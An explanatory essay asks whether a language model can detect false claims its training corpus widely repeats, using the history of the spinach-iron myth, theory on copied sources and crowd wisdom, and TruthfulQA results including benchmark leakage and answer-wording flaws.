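# Can a language model detect false claims that its training data widely repeats?

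## What is a shared error in a training corpus, and what would it mean to detect one from inside?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Its makers collect a large body of writing, the training corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal settings to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the program can answer questions, translate and write software.

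A pretraining corpus has no labels marking which sentences are true. Some are false, and some of the false ones occur far more often than their corrections. It is an open question whether a model can detect such an error using only what it has learned from the same corpus.

Pretraining reduces the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that occurred. The log-probability, ln p, is zero when p is 1 and becomes more negative as p falls. Suppose a hundred passages in the corpus contain the phrase "spinach is a … source of iron", with "good" in the gap in ninety of them and "poor" in ten. If the model gives "good" probability q and "poor" probability 1 − q, its average penalty for that word is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). The penalty is smallest, about 0.33, at q = 0.9. If the model instead gave "poor" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 2.08. These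 penalties depend only on the model's probabilities and how often each word appears, so they would be the same whichever claim were true.

Real training differs from this sum because a model predicts from context, and the ten dissenters may all have written in dietetics journals. If the model learns that, it can put a high probability on "poor" after the opening of a journal article and on "good" after the opening of a cartoon synopsis, and its penalty falls below 0.33. Nothing in the objective stops a model from keeping the two views apart, or from working out which of them fits the published measurements, but the objective rewards this only where it helps the model predict other text.

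### Inherited errors and other kinds

Many of a model's false statements don't repeat a false claim in the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would produce errors even from a corpus without any. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one can only guess. Under their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent answers for at least 20% of birthday facts. People usually call these invented answers hallucinations.

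Kalai and colleagues class the errors a model inherits from its training data as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not treat them formally. They write p for the distribution of the training text and E for the set of plausible falsehoods, and they assume p(E) = 0, which excludes inherited errors. Under that assumption, a model that matched p exactly would never err. If p(E) were 0.05 instead, such a model would produce a falsehood one time in twenty, because it would reproduce the falsehoods in the training text at the same rate.

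*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of popular misconceptions, defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution. The paper distinguishes these from errors caused by a lack of ability, such as when GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that learns its training corpus better should make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

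A shared systematic error is a false claim that many texts repeat in the same form, so that the mistakes do not cancel out. Inherited errors are hard to correct when many writers share them in this way. *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016) records that newspapers around 1900 sometimes called the physiologist Gustav von Bunge "Professor Bünge" and sometimes "the chemist Bingo". These misprints are random errors, and because they vary, a reader with enough of the newspapers could recover the right name by counting. But the same newspapers agreed that spinach was rich in iron, so counting would only make that false claim look better supported.

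Deliberate lies can fall on either side of this division, since a lie depends on what the writer knew. *Fake!* (Hamblin, 1981), a light-hearted survey of scientific fraud for the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*, describes a New York researcher who coloured a white skin graft black with a felt-tip pen to pass it off as foreign tissue. If other writers had copied that result in good faith, it would have become a shared error like any other, and the copies would have contained no evidence of the fraud. The same article opens with a falsehood that Hamblin believed. A model might also state something that conflicts with information it has stored, which is a failure of honesty, not of detection.

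### The iron in spinach

Spinach does contain iron, but the popular claim is that it is an exceptionally good source. *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (Sutton, 2010) cites US government tables that give 6.43 mg for a 180 g serving of boiled spinach and 4.42 mg for a 170 g hamburger patty. However, the body can use only a fraction of the iron in spinach, and *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014) adds that spinach does not have significantly more iron than other green vegetables.

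Mielewczik and Moll trace the claim to a small table from 1846, the first analysis of iron in spinach. The physiologist Jacob Moleschott reprinted it in a popular handbook in 1850, and two years later an encyclopaedia entry described the vegetable as rich in iron. In 1872 the French chemist Boussingault published a much lower value, 4.5 mg per 100 g, without mentioning the earlier reports. In an 1892 footnote, Bunge pointed out that one analysis in Emil von Wolff's standard compilation implied half a gram of iron per 100 g of dried leaves, which he called 16 times too high.

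Bunge's own measurements still placed spinach above most foods, however, and he recommended it for infants. He lectured on the subject in 1895, and *Nature* printed a short notice. By 1910, more than two hundred newspapers had run the story.

Bunge had measured dried leaves, which made another mistake possible. *Dietetic Notes* (1908), a medical note, lists spinach at 40 mg of iron per 100 g, more than cabbage or egg yolk, but warns that the figures are for dry matter. Fresh spinach is about 90% water, so 100 g of fresh leaves would contain only about 4 mg of iron, close to Boussingault's value. Anyone who copied the table without the warning overstated the iron in fresh spinach about tenfold. According to Mielewczik and Moll, a German article criticized textbooks for this mistake in 1960.

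The explanation changed in 1972, when the British nutritionist Arnold Bender told an audience that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point". In a 1977 letter to *The Spectator*, he wrote that it "appears to have been based on" one. The blog post *The wrong old narrative* prints both passages. In 1981, Hamblin stated without hedging, and without giving a source, that German chemists in the 1930s had shown that the original workers "put the decimal point in the wrong place". In his blog post *Spinach* (2010), he said he had gone back through the article's bibliography and found no mention of Popeye in any of it. He thought he had read the story in *Reader's Digest* but had never been able to find it there.

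Sutton himself told the story to an audience in Manchester in December 2009, taking it mostly from a BBC web page. The next day he looked for its source, expecting the search to take half an hour. The BBC page gave no references, and neither did the university site that *The Guardian* linked to. An anaesthetists' newsletter cited a supermarket. Where writers did name a source, Sutton found none earlier than Hamblin. Rekdal describes how such borrowing makes one unsupported statement look like several independent ones that support one another. He thinks the decisive step probably came when Hamblin presented Bender's suggestion as fact.

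That last point looks too neat. Mielewczik and Moll found a syndicated American newspaper article from 1979 that already stated as fact that someone had misplaced a decimal point. They suggest that Hamblin may have confused *Reader's Digest* with *Science Digest*, which covered spinach the same year. They also reject Sutton's conclusion that Bender made the story up, since German writers had been reporting a tenfold discrepancy since 1960. *The wrong old narrative* suggests that Bender or a colleague misremembered a real decimal error, from a 1939 paper on butter beans, as one about spinach. The idea is ingenious, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it. None of these writers has found a misplaced decimal point that explains spinach's reputation. The nearest candidate is a column in Wolff's tables that adds up to 101.7% and would come close to 100% if one digit were moved, but Mielewczik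 and Moll, who noticed it, think that explanation unlikely.

So there are two shared errors, and the second circulates as a correction of the first. A model that simply accepted every debunking would be roughly right about the iron but wrong about the decimal point.

### Corrected, refutable and unopposed errors

How much a model could possibly detect depends on what else its corpus contains. A claim's popularity, or how often texts assert it, is distinct from its evidential support, or how much observations and independent testimony raise the probability that it is true. A popular claim with poor support can be in one of three positions.

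A corrected error is one whose correction appears somewhere in the corpus. For example, one misconception in the test by Lin and colleagues is that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Many people repeat this claim, but medical writers explicitly contradict it. The model has to give the minority view its proper weight.

A refutable error is a false claim that no text in the corpus corrects, but that other material in the corpus shows to be false. For example, forty guidebooks might date a village inn to 1650, and nobody disputes it, but a land survey from 1702 shows an empty field on the plot. Detecting the error requires comparing the guidebooks with the survey.

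An unopposed error is one that nothing in the corpus contradicts. Suppose every recipe site credits a cake to a baker who never existed, and no record of the town's bakers survives. A model could at most notice that the claim has little support, and a case from ecology suggests that even this takes some work. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. The estimate might be right, but if all 76 articles drew on the 1987 publication, they add no support beyond what it supplied.

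The same falsehood can go from unopposed to refutable to corrected as the corpus grows. The inflated iron figure does so in the corpus of a vintage language model, which stops at a chosen historical date. If the corpus stops in 1860, it contains the high analyses and their reprints but, as far as the history by Mielewczik and Moll shows, no rival measurement, so the error is unopposed. If it stops in 1880, it can include Boussingault's low value, which he never compared with the older ones, so the error is refutable. From 1892 it can include Bunge's footnote, so the error counts as corrected, though the great wave of newspaper stories was still to come. The decimal-point story was likewise refutable for decades from old analyses, then corrected in print from 2010.

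The labels apply only to exact claims. Bunge, for example, corrected a number but left spinach's reputation intact. A correction in the corpus may also have had little effect on the model, which may fail to retain something like a single German footnote.

### Where a signal could lie

Detection "from inside" means that the evidence comes from the trained model itself. The most obvious evidence is its output. A researcher can ask the model whether a claim is true, or compare the log-probabilities it assigns to rival statements, summing over the tokens in each. In the multiple-choice version of their test, Lin and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to each true and false answer to a question. The model's score is the share of the total probability assigned to the true answers.

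A language model's probabilities can fail to separate true statements from widely repeated errors. Kalai and colleagues classify a string as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. That threshold is sensible in their setting, where the corpus contains no falsehoods. But a falsehood that thousands of writers repeat may well exceed it and be classified as valid. Odd phrasing can also make a true sentence improbable.

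Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. At a given layer, they form a long list, a, for each token. A truth probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in this list by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability that the statement is true. The probability is σ(w·a + b), where w is the list of weights. If true and false statements separate along w, researchers call it a truth direction. In principle, the activations could mark the spinach claim as false while the output repeats it. But they could equally well encode what most writers would assert. On easy facts such as capital cities, that is nearly the same as the truth, so a probe's success there doesn't show which of the two it detects.

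A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related model R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. For spinach, the useful steps would be to recall 40 mg for dried leaves, recall that fresh leaves are mostly water, and divide by ten. Reasoning matters most for refutable errors because no single text has to contain the whole chain. But the same trained predictor produces the steps, and it may just as easily write out the decimal-point story.

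Detection from inside excludes looking up the answer, whether by web search or in a document in the prompt, and using labels from a person that mark which claims are true. The second rule is hard to keep in practice because researchers usually fit a probe to statements they have already marked true or false. If those statements are about capital cities and the test is about spinach, the probe has had outside help with how the activations represent truth, but no help with spinach. Unsupervised elicitation avoids even that help, because it tries to draw out a model's knowledge without any truth labels.

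After pretraining, companies train their chatbots further, often on human judgements of answers. Kalai and colleagues note that this stage reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When a chatbot rejects the knuckle-cracking myth, it may be drawing on the medical texts in its corpus, or it may have learned to do so from raters who marked the myth down.

A right answer on spinach would prove little by itself. A model that labeled every popular claim false would correctly reject both the claim that spinach is unusually rich in iron and the story that a misplaced decimal point started it, but it would also reject the claim that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. To count as detecting shared errors, a model has to flag popular falsehoods more often than it flags popular truths.

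## When should repetition count as evidence?

Repetition is often good evidence for a claim, because most claims that people repeat are true. But some widely repeated claims are false, such as the stories about spinach. A repetition is stronger evidence if the person repeating the claim had a separate way of finding out whether it was true.

Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds and then finds it in a source that is right 70% of the time. The source would assert the claim with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 7/3. The odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. If five such sources assert the claim independently, the reader multiplies by 7/3 five times and gets odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. But if four of the sources copied the first without checking,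 they would have repeated its answer whether or not it was true. Their reports multiply the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 70%.

Readers seldom know which of these cases they are in. Suppose this reader thinks it equally likely that all five sources worked independently and that four copied the fifth. Five matching reports would then appear with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.434 if the claim were true, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151 if it were false. The claim is therefore 74% likely to be true, which is much closer to the figure for copied reports than to the figure for independent ones. This is because five independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would all give the same answer only about 17% of the time, so unanimous reports suggest copying. With a hundred unanimous reports, the probability falls to 70%.

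That last result depends on each source being right only 70% of the time. If a hundred chemists agree on the formula of water, they need not have copied it from one another, since each would get it right alone.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents in modern form. An odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than 1/2, and whether one person is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with n and approaches 1. If p is 0.7, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 25.

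Independence requires more than people not influencing one another. A secret ballot prevents that influence, but voters who have read the same newspaper will still tend to make the same mistakes. The writers who mistook the iron content of dried spinach for that of fresh spinach could all have used the same table without ever having heard of one another. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) distinguishes four meanings of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on what the people have in common.

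One repair is to require independence only once the shared evidence is fixed. Given what the table shows, each reader's further errors may well be independent. But p must then exceed 1/2 for every body of evidence the group might share, which is hard to believe when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker theorem that requires only that people tend to be competent across the range of evidence they might face. Majorities in larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points toward the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the shared evidence misleads on a tenth of questions and points the right way on the rest, the majority gets that tenth wrong even in an unlimited crowd.

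When a question misleads most sources, their agreement on a claim is evidence against it. If five independent sources that are each right only 40% of the time agree on a claim, its probability falls from 50% to about 12%. One such question appeared in a pilot quiz for *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), where only 10% of people correctly answered whether Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. But a reader can count agreement against a claim only if they already know that the question is misleading.

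### How many votes a hundred sources are worth

Most real sources are neither independent nor exact copies. To handle the cases in between, score each source 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let v be the variance of each score and r the error correlation, here the correlation between any two sources' scores. The average of n scores then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

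m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here m equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. A hundred sources with an error correlation of 0.3 count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, so even a million would count as only 3.33.

Even this figure can overstate how reliable a majority vote is. For example, a hundred writers might each copy the same handbook with probability 0.55 and otherwise investigate the question independently, with the handbook and each investigation right 70% of the time. The correlation between two writers is then 0.55², or about 0.3. About 87 of the writers are right when the handbook is right, but only about 32 are when it is wrong. The majority therefore follows the handbook almost every time and is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single writer. A majority of three independent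 writers would be right 78% of the time.

The size of the majority is also evidence, though, and a reader who only checks which side is larger ignores it. In this example, a claim with 87 supporters out of a hundred is almost certainly true, but one with 68 is almost certainly false, because a 68–32 split is typical of a wrong handbook. A reader can infer this only if they know how the writers work.

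### How reasonable people come to share an error

People who copy one another can end up sharing an error even when each of them reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how with a simple model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a remedy, that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p, and sees what everyone earlier chose but not their clues.

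The first person follows their own clue. The second person can infer that clue from the first person's choice. If the second person's clue matches it, they make the same choice; if it conflicts, the odds are even and they toss a coin. Suppose the first two people both adopt the remedy. If p is 0.7, their choices alone make it 75% likely that the remedy works. An unfavourable clue would lower the third person's estimate to 57%, which is still above half, so the third person adopts whatever their clue. Later people therefore can't infer the third clue from that choice. The fourth person and everyone after them have the same evidence from earlier choices as the third did, so they adopt too. Economists call this an informational cascade. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

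When clues are 70% reliable, the paper's formula implies that about 25% of cascades settle on the wrong choice. If people could see one another's clues, those far enough down the queue would almost certainly choose correctly. In a cascade, a thousand people making the same choice are no better evidence than the first two whose choices agreed.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use the model to explain why fashions collapse suddenly. A cascade depends on so little information that one new public fact can overturn it. Cascades create a worse problem for a corpus, because people who rationally set aside their unfavourable clues never publish them. Later readers find a long record of adoption and no record of the doubts. Writers can prevent this by publishing their measurements along with their conclusions, so that later readers can combine the measurements.

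The spinach story fits the model only loosely, since newspapers around 1900 mostly seem to have passed it on without weighing private clues. The story also kept spreading despite Bunge's footnote, the kind of public fact that ought to break a cascade.

### Methods that do more than count

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how reliable sources are when the right answers are unknown. It considers patient records, where several doctors may record the same fact differently. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

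The result can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third, more accurate annotator puts it in category 2. Only 20% of all items belong to category 1, and both annotators who chose it often choose it wrongly. Multiplying each category's base rate by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if the item belonged to that category yields 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the probability of category 1 is only 11%.

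The method can estimate such rates only if each source answers many questions, its error rates stay the same across questions, and the sources' errors are independent given the true answer. The sources must also usually be right, because with two categories, reversing every answer and every error rate in a solution produces a second solution that fits the data equally well. Passonneau and Carpenter therefore warn that the method fails if too many annotators always answer wrongly.

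Copying violates the independence condition and makes mistaken sources look like the best ones. The method measures reliability against the consensus, and copies of a mistaken source form that consensus because they agree with one another. Copying is easy on the web. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

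*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a way to detect copying between sources using only their answers. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two sources that make the same odd mistakes probably have a common origin, while two that agree on true answers may both simply be right. In one of the paper's settings, an independent source errs on 20% of questions, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources would then give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004. If one copied from the other, the probability would be about 0.16. A shared mistake thus multiplies the odds of copying by 400, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. Similarly, two newspapers that both credited the spinach findings to "the chemist Bingo" almost certainly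 had a common source, so a random error can help expose the copying of a systematic one.

The algorithm has no labels showing which answers are false, so it alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating which sources copied from others, and it gives copied answers less weight. Dong and colleagues tested it on listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting gave the right list of authors for 71% of them, and discounting copies raised this to 83%. Their best version, which also estimated each store's accuracy and counted similar lists as partial support, reached 89%.

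The method requires sources that overlap on many questions. Independent sources must be more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, and in the basic version the false answers must be equally tempting. Popular misconceptions violate that last condition. If a question has only one tempting wrong answer, people will often choose it independently, so under the same settings a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. An extended version partly accounts for this by treating a common false answer as weaker evidence of copying.

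The method also has little evidence to use when otherwise accurate sources share an isolated error. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues tested a group of falsifiers against 25 other sources. One falsifier was right about everything except the planted answer, and the rest copied 80% of its entries. Four falsifiers were enough to make the algorithm accept one false answer, but it took more than 700 to make it accept five. A mistake that careful handbooks share among hundreds of correct entries is much closer to the case with one false answer.

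The method becomes circular if the copiers are in the majority, because the algorithm then treats their mistakes as the truth and can't detect shared errors. Dong and colleagues try to avoid this by testing for copying before they count votes. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) found that the problem persists in a related method for polling language models. Berti-Equille also found no statistic that could be computed without the right answers and used to predict when discounting an agreeing group would help.

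### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city in that state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. In a hypothetical vote, 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both percentages but not which situation is real, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule correctly chooses it. If Philadelphia were the capital, the yes vote would be 90%, and the rule would choose "yes"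 for the same reason.

In the survey, yes voters expected almost everyone to agree with them, while no voters expected to be outnumbered. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

The proof that the rule works assumes a very large group whose members' private evidence is independent given the true answer. Members must also know how people would vote in each possible situation and use Bayes' rule to make their predictions, although the rule still works under some departures from this. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so the answer may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

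A corpus contains no survey of what people predict others will say, but phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" provide similar information. A writer who uses one knows the common view and rejects it, while someone who holds the common view may never have heard of the alternative. This asymmetry resembles the one in the Philadelphia survey, but it also appears when the debunking is itself false, as in the decimal-point story.

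### Two worlds that produce the same corpus

Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence ratings are not enough to identify the right answer. They construct two questions, one whose right answer is no and one whose right answer is yes. On both, two-thirds of people vote yes, yes voters are 67% confident, and no voters are 83% confident. Because the data are identical, even an unlimited number of votes and ratings could not distinguish the two questions. People's predictions of the vote would distinguish them, since ideal respondents would expect an 81% yes vote on the question whose answer is no and a 42% yes vote on the other.

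The same reasoning extends from a survey to everything people have written:

1. A method that sees only the corpus must give the same verdict whenever the corpus is the same. If it involves chance, it must give each verdict with the same probability.
2. For some claims, there are two possible worlds in which people would have written the same corpus, although the claim is true in one world and false in the other.
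3. For such a claim, the method therefore gives the same verdict in both worlds.
4. A verdict of "true" is wrong in one world, and a verdict of "false" is wrong in the other.

So no method can use the corpus alone to tell the two worlds apart. In Bayesian terms, the odds after reading the corpus equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by the ratio of the corpus's probability in one world to its probability in the other. If that ratio is 1, a reader who was 90% confident in one world before reading is still 90% confident afterward. The reader may well be right, but only because of assumptions made beforehand. Some such assumptions are sensible. For example, Dawid and Skene's method needs the assumption that most sources are usually right in order to choose between its two mirror-image solutions.

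A cleverer method or more computing power would not help. The argument applies to a language model that has only been pretrained, just as it does to a simple tally, provided that the model's makers chose the training procedure without regard to the claim. However, the argument does not cover mathematics. The product of 1241 and 123 is 152,643 in every possible world, so a method that calculates can reject a wrong answer even if every text repeats it.

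For claims about the world, one can dispute the premise that the corpus would be the same whether a claim were true or false. Real texts contain much more than assertions for or against a claim. People who copy a claim also repeat misprints and turns of phrase, people who disagree sometimes publish their objections, and people who measure things for some other purpose record figures. If fresh spinach had ten times as much iron as it does, Boussingault would presumably have published a much higher value in 1872. A corpus without authors and dates loses some of this evidence, and source labels could restore it.

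This reply works well for corrected errors. A reader can compare the dissenter's record on other questions with the majority's, or check whether the dissenter offers a measurement while the others only assert the claim. The reader still has to assume that a good record on other questions predicts accuracy on this one.

The reply also applies to errors that other evidence can refute, and in those cases signs of copying can determine which claim is more probable. For example, forty guidebooks date an inn to 1650, but a 1702 survey shows an empty field. Suppose each guidebook is 70% reliable and a survey of this kind is wrong one time in twenty. If the guidebooks were independent, their combined odds would be about 500 trillion to 1 in favour of the early date, and the survey would barely change the conclusion. If all forty copied one guidebook, their combined odds would be only 7 to 3. The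 survey would then multiply those odds by 1/19, reducing the probability that the inn existed by 1650 from 70% to 11%.

The reply helps much less with unopposed errors. Shared wording might show that a hundred recipe sites all copied the invented baker from one source. But that source's report is still slight evidence that the baker existed if the source is right more often than not, and if the source is worthless, the reader is back at the prior odds. Neither result shows that the baker is fictional. If the town's newspapers survived and never mentioned the baker when they should have, that would be evidence of an invention, but then the error would be refutable.

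## Do language models still repeat popular misconceptions?

Language models repeated many popular misconceptions in 2021, and the chatbots of 2025 repeated far fewer. This improvement is not strong evidence that models can detect errors their training data widely repeats, because researchers have mostly tested them on famous myths that people have already corrected in writing. Some models may also have learned the answers from the tests themselves.

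### The 2021 results

In 2021, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions for TruthfulQA, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. GPT-3's score therefore shows how it did on questions meant to make it answer falsely, and it was wrong much less often in general.

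An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so more than a third were truthful but uninformative. The human score for truthfulness was 94%, but it came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. People answering from memory would probably do worse.

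In tests by Lin and colleagues, larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest repeated the superstition about seven years of bad luck. A likely reason is that larger models learn their training text more closely and so repeat more of its false claims, which are called imitative falsehoods. Always choosing the model's most probable next token, as Lin and colleagues did, could exaggerate the effect. If 60% of passages about smashing a mirror mention bad luck, a small model might not learn the connection at all, but a large model that learned the exact percentage would mention bad luck every time.

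Odd phrasing might instead have confused the larger models. To check, Lin and colleagues wrote questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions, and larger models did better on those. Small models might also have looked truthful only because they were vague, as with the mirror. The multiple-choice version rules that out because it compares the probabilities of fixed answers. On that version too, a model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than one from the same family with 125 million. However, no model did significantly better than random guessing there, so the larger models had not lost knowledge that the small ones had.

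### Why scores rose

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 base models, which have had only pretraining, from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew and then began to rise. The turning point ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. For Pythia, the family that Amin studied most closely, the estimate is 3.5 billion, but the margin of error extends to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so its family's scores may never have started to rise.

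Phi and Qwen3, two model families whose makers curated the training text, showed no fall at any size. Amin credits the curation but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed between Qwen3 and its predecessor. If curation is the reason, the improvement may have come from a corpus with fewer misconceptions or more corrections, rather than from a better ability to distinguish true claims from false ones in the same corpus.

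Post-training helped too. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, found that base models scored well below chatbots on TruthfulQA, even when the two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They suggest that companies may have trained their chatbots to do well on TruthfulQA or similar questions. If so, some of the improvement came from people telling the model which answers were true, and detection from inside excludes that kind of help. The strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to the human level. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

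Chatbots also do well on myths about psychology. Koopman and Zuccon (*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, 2025) asked four chatbots whether 50 statements, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", were true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In two sets of human answers from an earlier study, people accepted 63% and 51%.

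### Wrong answers and leaked questions

TruthfulQA can mark correct answers as wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined the answers by Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, that were marked wrong on the original multiple-choice version. They concluded that more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the whole test, could have been correct. One reference answer is that there is no strong evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which some research disputes. Another is that "WIKI" does not stand for anything, while the model reasonably explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". A difference of a few points between two good models therefore means little.

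Bang and colleagues also say that TruthfulQA has entered training data and is therefore saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. They do not measure its saturation or its presence in training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a database of results, lists the original multiple-choice version as not saturated, but its 150 models come from the first version of a leaderboard for open models, so the test could still be too easy for the latest chatbots.

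Lin and colleagues put the questions online with their answers, so models may have been trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes into training data, including scraped copies of the test files, blog posts that discuss the questions, and deliberate inclusion by companies that want a higher score. Filters that remove exact copies can miss paraphrases.

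The amount of test material that leaks seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models a test question and let them keep writing after they answered it. They then checked whether the models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the right answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none. TruthfulQA was not among the 20 benchmarks they tried, so its leakage could be anywhere in that range.

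When test items leak into training data, they inflate the score on most benchmarks. In a test of shared misconceptions such as TruthfulQA, leakage also changes the kind of error being tested. Each TruthfulQA item pairs a misconception with its correction, so training data that includes the benchmark also includes a correction of every misconception in it.

### Choosing the right answer without the question

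Another flaw in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was that several of the four or five wrong answers to a question often paraphrased each other, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out to find the single correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% this way without seeing the question.

In response, Lin, Chua and Evans released a version that pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer. They found that nearly all models scored higher on it and took this as a sign that the models had not been exploiting the flaw. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing gets half of the new questions right but at most a fifth of the old ones. A model could have picked the odd one out in the old version and still scored higher on the new one.

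In the new version, the wording of the answers also gives clues to which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined the 790 pairs of answers in this version using only six features of the wording. According to the paper's project page, these are whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length and how often it repeats words. Namjoo and colleagues fitted a simple formula that uses these features to estimate the probability that an answer is true. On pairs they had held back for testing, the formula classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

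Negation was by far the most useful clue. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

To clean the test, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the pattern and refitted the formula. Once the clues had almost stopped predicting the correct answers, they put back any pairs they could without making the clues useful again. On the 476 pairs that remained, the six clues gave an accuracy of 52.2%. Language models' own scores may fall much less, since a model could answer correctly without relying on the clues. The rankings of 14 open models on the cleaned and full tests were similar, with a correlation of 0.915.

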